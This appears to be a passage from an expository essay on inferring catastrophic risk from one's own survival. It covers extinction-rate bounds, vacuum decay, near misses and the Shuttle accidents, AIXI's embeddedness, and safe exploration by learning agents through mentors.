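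How to reason from one's own existence in cases like this is still an open question. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) considers many planets that each have the same unknown chance of developing life, and compares two rules that an observer on one of them might use. Under one rule, the observer's existence carries no information about that chance when the number of planets is very large. The paper finds no natural test within this example that would settle which rule is right.

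The defence also requires all the planets to share the same unknown rate. If half the planets have a rate of 1/11 and the other half a rate of 1/2, nearly all the survivors with two eruptions live on planets with the lower rate, so someone drawn at random from those survivors should conclude that their own planet probably has the lower rate. The shadow is therefore more plausible for vacuum decay, whose rate would depend on physical laws that apply everywhere, than for eruptions, whose rate may depend on each planet's geology.

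Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts that survival may cause humanity to underestimate the risk of natural catastrophes. But he estimates that in most plausible cases, correcting for this shortens the estimate of how long the Earth will stay habitable by a factor of only ten to a hundred, which still leaves at least millions of years. He is more concerned that a catastrophe, such as runaway global warming, may be long overdue, so that a surprisingly small human action could trigger it.

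This concern assumes that the conditions for a catastrophe build up over time. If we know how quickly they build up, a long quiet period means greater danger, just as the machine should expect more danger from a seal it knows is wearing out. If we do not know how quickly they build up, a survivor who counts survival as evidence should also take the quiet period as a sign that they build up slowly.

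## Bounding the risk of extinction from the length of survival

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to bound the rate of catastrophes that nobody survives. As evidence they used the Earth's late formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, instead of its survival. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used our species' survival for about 200,000 years, then calculated how much selection might weaken their result.

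### The Earth's formation date

Suppose that sterilising events have struck every region of the universe at random since the Big Bang, on average once every τ years. A region then has a probability of e^(−t/τ) of escaping for a time t. If a planet forms at time t_p and its first observers take a further t_o to evolve, its region must escape for the whole of t_p + t_o. The probability of that is

e^(−(t_p + t_o)/τ) = e^(−t_p/τ) × e^(−t_o/τ).

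Tegmark and Bostrom assume that observers take no longer to evolve on late planets than on early ones. The second factor then favours neither, but the first favours early planets, more strongly when τ is short. If τ is one billion years, a planet that formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang is about 60 times as likely to have escaped sterilisation as one that formed when the Earth did. If τ is ten billion years, it is only 1.5 times as likely. So if sterilising events were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early.

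To turn this into a bound, Tegmark and Bostrom took an estimate of f(t), the rate at which habitable planets form at time t, from other astronomers' simulations. They multiplied it by e^(−t/τ) and rescaled the result so that its total was one. The likelihood of a formation date at least as late as the Earth's is then

∫ f(t) e^(−t/τ) dt from 9.1 billion years onwards, divided by the same integral from the Big Bang onwards.

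This probability falls below 5 per cent if τ is less than 2.5 billion years, below 1 per cent if τ is less than 1.6 billion, and below 0.1 per cent if τ is less than 1.1 billion. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore reject those values at 95, 99 and 99.9 per cent confidence. The percentages measure how improbable the Earth's late formation would be at a given rate, and they don't give the probability of the rate.

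The calculation takes survival as given, but the formation date is still informative because its probability among survivors depends on the rate. The hiss in the machine example was informative for the same reason.

A planet's formation date carries information about the rate of sterilising events only if those events also prevent planets from forming. Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that most of the dangers on Tegmark and Bostrom's list don't. An asteroid can destroy life only on a planet that already exists, and a black hole that passed through our neighbourhood before the Sun formed would probably have moved on. For dangers like these, the factor e^(−t_p/τ) disappears, and early and late planets are equally likely to last until observers evolve, whatever the rate.

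Given Kent's objection, the method applies mainly to vacuum decay, since a region that had already decayed could not go on to form planets. Physicists can also estimate the risk of decay from theory. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), the Standard Model of particle physics implies that our vacuum is either stable or has a lifetime much longer than the age of the universe, but undiscovered particles could change this. A bound that doesn't rely on the Standard Model is therefore still useful.

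### The age of the human species

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider extinction from all natural causes together, including causes nobody has thought of. If the hazard is a small constant h per year, the chance of surviving t years is very close to e^(−ht). They compare each value of h with a baseline of one in a hundred million per year, at which a species would be almost certain to last 200,000 years.

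Their strictest limit is the hazard at which humanity's survival would be a million times less likely than at the baseline:

e^(−200,000h) = 1/1,000,000, so h = 13.8/200,000 = 0.000069.

That is about 1 in 14,500 per year, which they give as roughly 1 in 14,000. If they rule out only the rates that leave less than a 1 in 10 chance of surviving this long, 13.8 becomes 2.3 and the limit falls to 1 in 87,000. Using the age of the genus *Homo*, about two million years, makes both limits ten times lower.

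With a uniform prior over h, the posterior probability that the hazard exceeds the strict limit is about one in a million. But someone whose prior odds favoured a hazard at that limit over the baseline by a million to one would end with even odds between the two.

### Time for observers to appear

Early humans could not date fossils or estimate extinction rates. If our species needed a long time to learn to do this, then anyone who estimates humanity's extinction rate must find that humanity has already survived a long time, even if the rate is high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore calculate a corrected likelihood, which is the probability that humanity lasts at least 200,000 years, given that it lasts long enough to produce observers.

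In the simplest version, each year brings the same small chance that humans become observers, and the average wait is m years. The corrected likelihood is

e^(−ht) × [1 + hm(1 − e^(−t/m))].

The correction, in square brackets, is close to 1 when m is short and rises toward a ceiling of 1 + ht as m grows. Another version assumes that becoming observers always takes exactly w years. The corrected likelihood is then e^(−h(t − w)), as if the record had begun only when observers appeared. The table applies the million-to-one standard to both versions.

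| Time observers need | Limit on the yearly hazard if this is an average | Limit if this is an exact requirement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 14,500 | 1 in 14,500 |
| 20,000 years | 1 in 13,600 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 100,000 years | 1 in 12,600 | 1 in 7,200 |
| 190,000 years | 1 in 12,300 | 1 in 720 |
| 200,000 years | 1 in 12,300 | No limit |

The limit in the middle column never gets weaker than about 1 in 12,000, however long the average wait. Suppose the average wait is a million years and the hazard is one in a thousand per year. Very few species would produce observers, and those that did would mostly do so within the first thousand years or so, because few species would survive much longer. Their observers would find short records, so a record of 200,000 years is still strong evidence against such a hazard.

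If the requirement is exact, nobody can be early. If it also equals humanity's present age, the corrected likelihood is 1 at every hazard, so the record contains no information about the hazard, just as for a machine that takes its survival as given.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also consider versions between these extremes, such as a series of unlikely steps. If there are k rare steps, the species that complete them all typically take about k times as long as the average species survives. At an annual hazard of 1 in 14,500, a record of 200,000 years would be typical of the species that produce observers if there were about fourteen such steps.

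They consider the exact requirement, and anything close to it, implausible. At a hazard of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about one in 485 million. Anyone who attributes our survival to luck that extreme should also allow some chance that humans could have developed language, writing and science within ten thousand years, and it would be overconfident to put that chance below one in 485 million. They also point out that the signs of modern behaviour appeared at very different times in different places. Art and advanced tools existed in parts of Africa 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

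### What the corrected likelihoods leave out

Thomas thinks the correction was a mistake whatever we believe about how observers develop. The corrected likelihood treats humanity's survival until it produced observers as given, although that survival is itself evidence of a low hazard. It also omits the fact that observers had appeared by now rather than later.

Let F(t) be the probability that humans become observers within t years, if they last that long. Thomas assumes, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do, that natural hazards have no effect on how fast humans develop. The probability that humanity lasts at least t years and has produced observers by then is

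F(t) × e^(−ht).

F(t) is the same for every value of h, so it cancels when we compare hazards. This leaves the uncorrected likelihood, e^(−ht), and the limit is again 1 in 14,500.

The corrected likelihood leaves out evidence about whether and when observers appeared. Suppose observers take 200,000 years to appear on average, and compare a hazard of 1 in 14,500 with the baseline. The corrected likelihood favours the baseline by about 103,000 to 1. Humans would have had a 6.7 per cent chance of ever becoming observers at the higher hazard and a 99.8 per cent chance at the baseline. Including this difference raises the odds to about 1.5 million to 1. Including the appearance of observers within 200,000 years then lowers the odds to a million to 1, because species facing the higher hazard can produce observers only if they do so early.

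The correction is legitimate if the prior already reflects the survival that the correction conditions on, as with the likelihoods that Brewer and colleagues compared for the origin of life. However, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report no prior. A reader who based one on the extinction rates of other mammals and combined it with the corrected likelihood would leave out the evidence from humanity's survival up to the time when it produced observers.

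Thomas makes the same objection to the method based on planet formation. We know that the Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, that observers evolved about 4.6 billion years later, and that no vacuum decay reached us in all that time. If the timing of planets and observers is independent of vacuum decay, the part of the likelihood that depends on τ is

e^(−9.1/τ) × e^(−4.6/τ) = e^(−13.7/τ), with τ in billions of years.

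This falls to 5 per cent when τ is 13.7/ln 20, or about 4.6 billion years. Thomas gives the bound as 4.5 billion. The same formula gives the other bounds in the last column of the table below.

| Confidence level | Shortest τ allowed by the formation date | Shortest τ allowed by survival until now |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 billion years | 4.6 billion years |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years | 3.0 billion years |
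| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years | 2.0 billion years |

If τ were 2.5 billion years, the chance of escaping vacuum decay until now would have been 0.4 per cent, so survival is stronger evidence against that rate than the formation date is.

Tegmark and Bostrom have a better reply than Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, because vacuum decay would have the same rate everywhere. If the universe contains very many regions, someone who applies self-sampling to the observers in all of them should expect exactly the distribution of formation dates that Tegmark and Bostrom calculated. Self-indication gives Thomas's likelihood instead. The column that applies to vacuum decay therefore depends on which rule is used, but the bound changes by less than a factor of two.

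The same reply would work for human extinction only if many species shared our hazard, and there is little reason to think they do. The choice also matters far more for human extinction if observers need a fixed time close to 200,000 years, because it then determines whether the record gives a bound of 1 in 14,500 or no bound.

### Rates that change

Both methods assume a constant rate, though Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that their calculation also works for the average of a changing one. But the average can be low even if the rate has risen recently. If the natural hazard had been negligible until a thousand years ago, it could have been 1.4 per cent a year since then, and the average would still be within their strictest limit. They exclude this possibility by assuming that natural hazards have stayed constant or fallen.

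Vacuum decay violates the assumption of a constant yearly risk even if the laws of physics never change. A decay begins as a bubble that expands at nearly the speed of light, so we are in danger from any bubble that started anywhere from which light has had time to reach us. Kashyap, Mondal and colleagues (2015), in *Surviving in a Metastable de Sitter Space-Time*, calculate that this region has been growing by a larger volume each year. The danger per year is now about 3.7 times its past average and will eventually be about 56 times that average. The survival bound of 4.6 billion years applies to the past average, so the bound is about 1.2 billion years at today's rate and 80 million years at the eventual rate.

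A rising rate is a bigger problem for the formation-date method. The chance of escaping until t_p + t_o no longer splits into one factor for each period, so the result depends on how long observers usually take to evolve, which nobody knows. The likelihood of survival until now depends only on the total danger so far, so it can be calculated without knowing that time.

### Dangers with a short record

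A long record of survival bounds the risk only from dangers that were present while it accumulated. *Homo sapiens* has lived with asteroids and volcanoes throughout its history, but with nuclear weapons for only about 80 years. *Extinction of the human species* considers it likely that new technology will make even more devastating weapons possible, and humanity has no record of surviving those.

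Particle colliders are a partial exception, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature. Tegmark and Bostrom cite a safety report on an American collider, which suggested that nature would trigger any such disaster at least a thousand times as often as the machine. They combine this with their limit of about one natural catastrophe per billion years to get a risk from colliders of at most one in a trillion per year, which they call "reassuringly small". Kent replies that the report supports a factor of only ten under sufficiently cautious assumptions. He also disputes that one in a trillion is small enough, because the loss would include every future generation.

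We can still use the bound on natural extinction to assess a natural danger that modern life has made worse. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of a disease that spreads further because of air travel. Anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from such a disease above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14.

No comparable baseline exists for nuclear war. John F. Kennedy put the chance of one during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times their strictest limit for natural causes. Survival since 1945 is only weak evidence against a risk of this size. Their method, applied to 80 years instead of 200,000 and counting survival as full evidence,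 gives a limit of about 1 in 35 per year by the ten-to-one standard and about 1 in 6 by the million-to-one standard.

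## Finding evidence that does not depend on one's own survival

A quiet record never favours the more dangerous of two hypotheses, whether or not the survivor counts its survival as evidence. A survivor that underestimates a danger therefore needs other evidence to correct its estimate. The most direct evidence is the deaths of other agents that faced the same danger.

### Deaths of other agents

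Suppose the machine can read the logs of other machines of its type, and all of them share one unknown hazard. Each opening by each machine counts as one agent-period. The logs cover 1,000 agent-periods, and 30 of these ended in an explosion. With a uniform prior, Laplace's formula becomes

(deaths + 1) / (agent-periods + 2) = 31/1,002,

so the expected hazard is 3.1 per cent.

The machine can read about an explosion next door as easily as about a quiet opening, so its own survival does not filter these data. They also make it much less important whether the machine counts its own survival as evidence. If it has survived 50 openings and adds them to the total, its estimate is 31/1,052, or 2.9 per cent. If it takes its survival as given and leaves them out, its estimate stays at 3.1 per cent. Without the other logs, the two estimates would have been 1.9 per cent and 50 per cent.

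The filter applies again if one event can kill everyone. Suppose all the machines draw gas from the same main. An explosion in the main would destroy the reader too, so the logs can record only explosions that stayed within one machine. The logs are therefore good evidence about valves but almost no evidence about the main. Similarly, humanity can study the extinctions of other mammals, but it has never observed another species with nuclear weapons.

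### The chance of being an exception

The machine may also doubt that it shares the others' hazard. Suppose it assigns a 10 per cent probability to being immune, perhaps because its valve came from a different supplier, and suppose for simplicity that the others' hazard is exactly 3 per cent per opening. If the machine counts its survival as evidence, each quiet opening multiplies the odds that it is like the others by 0.97.

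| Openings survived | Probability of being like the others | Danger of the next opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.7% |
| 50 | 66% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 30% | 0.9% |
| 200 | 2% | 0.06% |

A machine that takes its survival as given stays in the top row.

After 200 openings, the first machine gives the thirty deaths almost no weight, although it has found nothing wrong with the logs. This is right if one machine in ten really is immune. Out of a thousand machines, all hundred immune ones would survive 200 openings, and only about two of the other 900 would. But if no machine is immune, two or three in a thousand will still survive that long, and each will calculate a 98 per cent probability that it is immune.

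The other machines' logs can also help show whether some machines are immune. A machine that follows a thousand others through 200 openings will find about 102 still running if a tenth are immune, and about two if none are. The count can't rule out an exemption that applies only to the machine reading the logs. If that machine initially gives such an exemption a probability of one in a million, it will need about 454 quiet openings to reach even odds, and a machine without the exemption has a one in a million chance of lasting that long.

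NASA officials once claimed an exemption of this sort. The physicist Richard Feynman describes it in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident. A safety officer had estimated the reliability of the Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters from the record of earlier rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer failure rate for mature designs, though the Shuttle had two boosters, which roughly doubled the risk. The officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0".

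The Shuttle's own record gave this claim little support. It had completed 24 flights before Challenger's last. If each booster had a 1 in 50 chance of failing, the chance of 24 flights without a booster failure was 38 per cent. Someone who began with a 10 per cent belief that the Shuttle was an exception should have raised it to about 23 per cent. Feynman collected estimates of the overall risk that ran from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Twenty-four safe flights favour the managers' figure only slightly, by less than 1.3 to 1.

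### Whether AIXI can learn from a destroyed twin

Other machines' explosions are evidence about the machine's own risk only because it starts with a substantial belief that it is the same kind of thing as they are. Critics of AIXI doubt that it could hold such a belief. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls an agent "embedded" if it is part of the world it reasons about, and calls AIXI "dualistic" because it cannot consider itself part of the environment it models.

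Bensinger argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that AIXI cannot learn by analogy because it has no hypothesis about which object in the world it is, even though it can simulate a human scientist who knows that brains are physical. AIXItl, a computable version that considers only programs within fixed limits of length and running time, exceeds those limits itself. It therefore cannot fully model a physically identical twin, and has no reason to apply what happens to the twin to itself.

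One commenter under the essay proposes putting several AIXItls in a room with cameras and mirrors, and letting each read the others' percepts through a socket. After long enough, one of them might find that the shortest program for everything it has seen computes its own percepts in the same way as theirs. If someone then drops an anvil on one machine, the rest will read the garbage that comes out of its socket and should conclude that anvils are bad for them too. Another commenter objects that the destruction of one machine does not end the stream of data to another machine watching it, so to the second machine it is "just a new input, no different in kind than any other".

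The watcher can compare the hypothesis that its data will end when its body fails with the hypothesis that its data will continue. Both can include the same physics of anvils and circuits, so both predict the twin's wreckage equally well. The odds between them therefore stay at the prior, however many twins the watcher sees destroyed.

The watcher can still learn from its twins' deaths what anvils do to bodies. Suppose it starts with a uniform prior over the chance that a falling anvil wrecks a machine, then sees anvils wreck thirty machines out of thirty. Its estimate of that chance rises from 50 per cent to 97 per cent. Its estimate of the chance that an anvil would end its own data also depends on how likely it thinks it is that its data end with its body. If it gives that a probability of 90 per cent, the estimate rises from 45 per cent to 87 per cent. If it gives it 1 per cent, the estimate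 rises from 0.5 per cent to just under 1 per cent.

The argument therefore depends on AIXI's prior, which weights programs by their length. Bensinger argues that a program needs an extra rule to stop, so a program that continues is shorter. A critic in the comments argues that the continuing program needs the extra rule, because it lets anvils wreck every machine but one and must single out the exception. Another commenter replies that every hypothesis AIXI uses must single out that machine anyway, because it has to specify whose sensors supply the percepts. If so, exempting the machine from destruction might add very little length.

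Nobody in the exchange calculates the difference in program length, but even twenty bits would make the prior favour the shorter hypothesis, whether mortality or continued data, by about a million to one. The answer also depends on the programming language in which AIXI measures length. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that some choices of language produce a "dogmatic" prior.

AIXI seems able to model itself as mortal, although the model cannot reproduce AIXI's own computations exactly. Bensinger says that a program that halts describes the end of everything, not a world that carries on without AIXI. But a program can also keep simulating the world after the machine's sensors fail and produce no more output. Wyeth adds in a later comment there that a silent program of this kind could sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis.

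Wyeth also relays Hutter's view that an agent would form such a model by watching itself act, as people see their own hands when they write. By Wyeth's account, the model might leave out the part of the hardware that produces and stores the agent's actions, which is where an anvil would do the most serious damage.

AIXI could get better evidence from losing part of itself. Another commenter imagines an agent that runs on linked machines in several places and pools their data. Whenever something destroys one machine, the agent can no longer observe or act in that place. Unlike the death of a twin, this loss tests a prediction about the agent's own percepts. The first loss refutes the hypothesis that the agent's data continue whatever happens to its hardware. A hypothesis could still make an exception for the last machine, but it would be an exception to a pattern the agent has observed in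 its own data.

### What theorists have proved about embedded AIXI

In a short post, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth (2025) reports finding no solid formal proof of the common claim that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) investigate a variant called joint AIXI in a paper of the same title. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as coming from outside the world, like button presses in a video game. Joint AIXI treats actions and percepts as one sequence and looks for programs that would generate both, so it can consider the possibility that the same laws govern its percepts and its behaviour.

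The change can make AIXI worse at learning. In Wyeth and Hutter's simplest environment, the agent sends a 0 or a 1 at each step and receives the same digit back as its reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI never settles on the rule for some endless sequence of actions. No computer could generate that sequence, and they do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose it.

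Normalisation repairs part of the failure. With it, joint AIXI learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes, provided that the percepts never stop. Whether this extends to environments with randomness is an open problem. The repair fits the question of death poorly, because normalising amounts to assuming survival at each step, and the condition that percepts never stop excludes histories in which the agent dies. The theorems concern how an agent learns the rules of an environment that keeps producing percepts. They do not show that AIXI believes itself immortal or would drop an anvil on its own hardware.

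Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of an earlier variant, reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses include programs that can query a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about other programs with access to the same device. Ordinary AIXI cannot exactly model a world that contains another AIXI, because such a world is not computable in the required sense. Reflective AIXI is at the same level of computability as the worlds it considers, so it can represent a twin that reasons as it does. This would answer Bensinger's complaint about twins, but the twin's death would still not favour one hypothesis about the survivor's own data over the other, because both would predict the death equally well.

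### Near misses

A survivor can also learn from occasions when the danger nearly killed it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, define near misses as events with a real chance of ending in disaster that, by luck, do not. Suppose a machine has a detector that registers gas leaks. A leak happens with unknown probability r at each opening, and a leak ignites and destroys the machine with unknown probability q. The danger per opening is r × q. If the machine has survived n openings, k of them with leaks, the likelihood of its log is proportional to

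r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k) × (1 − q)^k.

The first two factors contain only r and put the estimated leak rate near k/n. The last factor contains only q and falls as q rises. Each leak the machine survives therefore makes leaks look more common and less dangerous.

With uniform priors on both r and q, the estimated danger is (k + 1)/(n + 2) × 1/(k + 2). The table shows this estimate for a hundred openings. In the last column, the estimate also uses the results of a test in which an engineer released gas forty times in an empty chamber and the gas ignited twenty times.

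| Leaks survived | Estimated chance of a leak | Chance that a leak ignites, from the log alone | Danger of the next opening, from the log alone | Danger with the chamber tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 33% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 4.9% | 17% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 10.8% | 8% | 0.9% | 4.4% |

If the machine uses only the log, near misses raise its estimate of the danger, but ten leaks less than double it, because each leak without a fire is also evidence that leaks are harmless. The chamber tests make near misses stronger evidence of danger, because they keep the estimated chance of ignition at about 40 per cent even after ten leaks without a fire. Nobody had to survive the tests for their results to reach the machine.

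A machine that takes its survival as given cannot use the log to separate r from q. Four leaks in a hundred openings are explained equally well if leaks occur at 4 per cent of openings and are harmless, or if they occur at 29 per cent and nine in ten are fatal. If the machine counts its survival as evidence, the log is evidence for the first explanation over the second by about 23 trillion to one. The chamber tests would be strong evidence against harmless leaks whether or not the machine counts its survival.

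### How people respond to near misses

People do not seem to treat near misses as this calculation recommends. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option more often than people who did not.

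Some fall in perceived risk could be justified. *Management Insights* (2008), the journal's summary of this work, gives the example of foam debris, which regularly struck space shuttles during launch before one strike led to the loss of Columbia. The engineers already knew that strikes were common, so each safe return gave them no new information about r but some evidence for a lower q. With a uniform prior, though, the next strike would still have about a 1 per cent chance of being fatal after a hundred harmless ones.

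Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were updating in this Bayesian way. They concluded that a near miss lowers the risk people feel, without necessarily lowering the probability they would calculate. In *Close encounters*, Dillon likewise attributes the change to how dangerous the event seems, rather than to a new judgment of how likely it is. If that is right, the participants made an error that neither way of handling survival would justify, since both are rules for changing probabilities.

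How people interpret a near miss also affects the risks they take later. Tinsley and colleagues studied decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling, and found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards. The effect was weaker when people saw it as a disaster that almost happened, and they were more willing to take precautions. In the leak example, the first interpretation reflects the half of the evidence that the leak did no harm, and the second reflects the half that a leak occurred at all.

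### Knowing how the danger works

The chamber tests helped because they measured one step in the process that leads to an explosion. According to Feynman, makers of aircraft engines usually work this way, testing the materials first, then bearings and other parts on separate rigs, and only later the complete engine. A part can fail on a rig many times without killing anyone. NASA designed the Shuttle's main engine as a whole, with little of this preliminary work, so engineers had to study cracks in its turbine blades on complete engines, which was slow and expensive.

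A survivor may need to know the mechanism to tell whether surviving should raise or lower its estimate of the danger. Feynman wrote that in Russian roulette a safe first shot "is little comfort for the next". Suppose a revolver has six chambers, and there are even odds that it holds one bullet or none. The first shot has an 8.3 per cent chance of being fatal. Surviving it is evidence that the gun is empty, whether or not the player spins the cylinder again. If the player spins it, the danger of the second shot falls to 7.6 per cent. If the player does not, the danger rises to 9.1 per cent, because the bullet, if there is one, must be in one of the five remaining chambers.

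The Challenger accident involved a similar misreading. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the solid-fuel boosters, and on earlier flights hot gas had eroded some of them. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a cutting experiment. Officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. A new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

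The officials had a mathematical model of the erosion, but they had fitted its formula to data without understanding the physical process. Some data points were twice as high as the fitted curve and others half as high. The model also required the strength of the gas stream as an input, and this depended on unpredictable holes in the putty around the joint. The model therefore gave little assurance that the next erosion would not be three times as deep.

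Tests of parts must also match the conditions of use. Test engines often ran at 109 per cent of their rated power, while Challenger was to fly at 104 per cent. Data on the blade material suggested that cracks took about twice as long to appear at the lower power, so engineers halved the running times at 104 per cent to make them comparable with those at 109 per cent. Feynman notes that nobody had studied how much uncertainty this introduced.

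## Choosing actions when a fatal mistake teaches nothing

An agent that can choose whether to face a danger also controls how much evidence it gets about it. Suppose the machine may now leave its valve shut. Each opening earns a bonus of 1 unit, and staying alive is worth 100 units whatever the machine does with the valve. If the hazard is h, one opening adds

1 − 100h

to what the machine can expect. This is zero at a hazard of 1 per cent. In general, the break-even hazard is the bonus divided by the value of continued life.

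### Two machines that never agree

Two machines have valves from the same supplier. As before, a sound valve has no hazard and a faulty one has a hazard of 10 per cent. The first machine assigns a 20 per cent probability to a fault, which gives an expected hazard of 2 per cent, so it leaves the valve shut. A shut valve behaves the same whether it is sound or faulty, so the estimate is still 2 per cent after a million hours.

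The second machine thinks a fault is 5 per cent likely. It expects a hazard of 0.5 per cent, so it opens the valve. If it counts its survival as evidence, its estimate of the hazard falls to 0.18 per cent after ten openings and 0.008 per cent after forty. By then it would open the valve for a bonus of less than a hundredth of a unit. If it takes its survival as given, its estimate stays at 0.5 per cent and it keeps opening the valve for the original bonus.

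If both valves are sound, the first machine gives up a unit every hour and never learns that its valve is sound. If both are faulty, the second machine explodes at its tenth opening on average. Either way, their beliefs don't converge. The first machine's odds of a fault start at 4.75 times the second's, and the ratio rises to 321 once the second has survived forty openings.

A machine that plans ahead may accept a first opening that looks bad in isolation, because surviving it makes later openings look better. If p is the probability of a fault, a plan to open the valve up to n times is worth

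(1 − p) × n − 90p × (1 − 0.9^n).

The 90 is the 100 units lost in an explosion, minus the ten bonuses a machine collects on average from a faulty valve before the valve explodes. For the first machine, a plan of one opening is worth −1, nineteen openings −0.4 and twenty openings +0.2, so it should start if it has at least twenty openings ahead of it. With a hundred openings ahead, the break-even probability of a fault is about 53 per cent. Planning ahead raises this threshold, but a machine whose probability of a fault is above it still never opens the valve.

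Suppose the first machine has exactly twenty openings ahead of it and starts. After one quiet opening, it continues if it counts its survival as evidence. If it instead takes its survival as given, its estimate is still 20 per cent with only nineteen openings left, so it stops, having run a risk that was not worth running for one opening alone.

### Why guaranteed learning is dangerous

One might want an agent that cannot get stuck as the first machine did. Theorists call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from wherever it has ended up. An agent in an inescapable trap meets this standard, whatever mistakes led it there, because nothing it could do there would be any better.

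Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this standard is dangerous. They assume that the true environment offers no way to stay close to the maximum reward for ever. Suppose the agent opens the valve a few times and then never again. Another computable environment matches the true one until the next opening and then gives the maximum reward for ever. The agent's history is the same in both, so it would leave the valve shut in the second environment too and get less than the best achievable reward there, which would break the guarantee. The agent must therefore keep trying every computable plan in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring.

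Some of those plans may be fatal. If a recurring situation allows a plan with at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, the agent has at most about a one in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand attempts, and it never stops trying. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. They call the second outcome incapacitation, on the grounds that an advanced agent in the real world could lose that ability only by losing much of its power to act. The term doesn't fit every case, since an agent that had made itself indestructible would also have lost the ability to destroy itself.

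In their framework, percepts never stop, so destruction must be represented as an event within the history, such as a permanent reward of zero. The theorem applies to any agent with the guarantee, whatever its prior and however it treats its own survival.

The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI lacks the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues show how a Bayesian agent can stop exploring even when exploration is not fatal. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with an even chance that this step never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.59. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent gives up, even if the rewards would have started at step 101. Cohen and colleagues consider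 it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring, given what continuing would entail. But stopping early does not make AIXI safe. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that whether AIXI avoids traps or heads into them depends on its prior.

A stricter standard compares the agent's performance with the best it could have done from the beginning. The shortfall is its regret, and an agent learns successfully in this sense if its average regret per step goes to zero. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives two environments that together make this impossible without help. In the first, action A gives a reward of 1 at every step, and action B leads to an inescapable state with no reward. In the second, the actions are swapped. Before its first choice, the agent cannot tell which environment it is in, and it cannot undo a wrong choice.

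Most learning algorithms assume that no mistake can be catastrophic. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that trial and error works only under this assumption. If some mistakes can be catastrophic, the agent needs information about the danger from another source.

### Learning from what a mentor avoids

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor. Its initial uncertainty is finite, which limits how much it can learn, so the probability of handing over falls to zero. In the limit, Mentee gets at least as much reward as the mentor would. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor's actions, but the theorem does not guarantee that Mentee's own choices are safe, and they could still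 destroy it if it generalises badly.

They tested Mentee in a ten-by-ten grid in which a fifth of the squares held traps with a reward of −30 for ever. Mentee learned about the traps from the mentor, which knew where they were but otherwise moved at random. Over twenty runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and three agents designed to be asymptotically optimal. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. All the learning agents started with the same beliefs about what a square might contain, so they differed mainly in how they explored.

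Kosoy's agent draws explicit conclusions from an advisor's choices. It assumes that the advisor never takes an action that would reduce long-run value, and that it takes the best action with at least some minimum probability. Suppose this minimum is 10 per cent, and that opening the valve is the best action if the valve is sound. When the machine hands over control, the advisor leaves the valve shut with probability 1 if the valve is faulty and at most 0.9 if it is sound. After forty such refusals, a machine that started at even odds should think a fault at least 98.5 per cent likely. Forty quiet openings had lowered the same belief from 50 per cent to 1.5 per cent. If the advisor opens the valve once, the machine can conclude that the valve is sound.

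The machine can therefore become more confident that the danger exists without an explosion, but only because the advisor already knew about it, perhaps from other machines' explosions or from tests of the parts. A timid advisor that knew nothing about the danger would make the same forty refusals.

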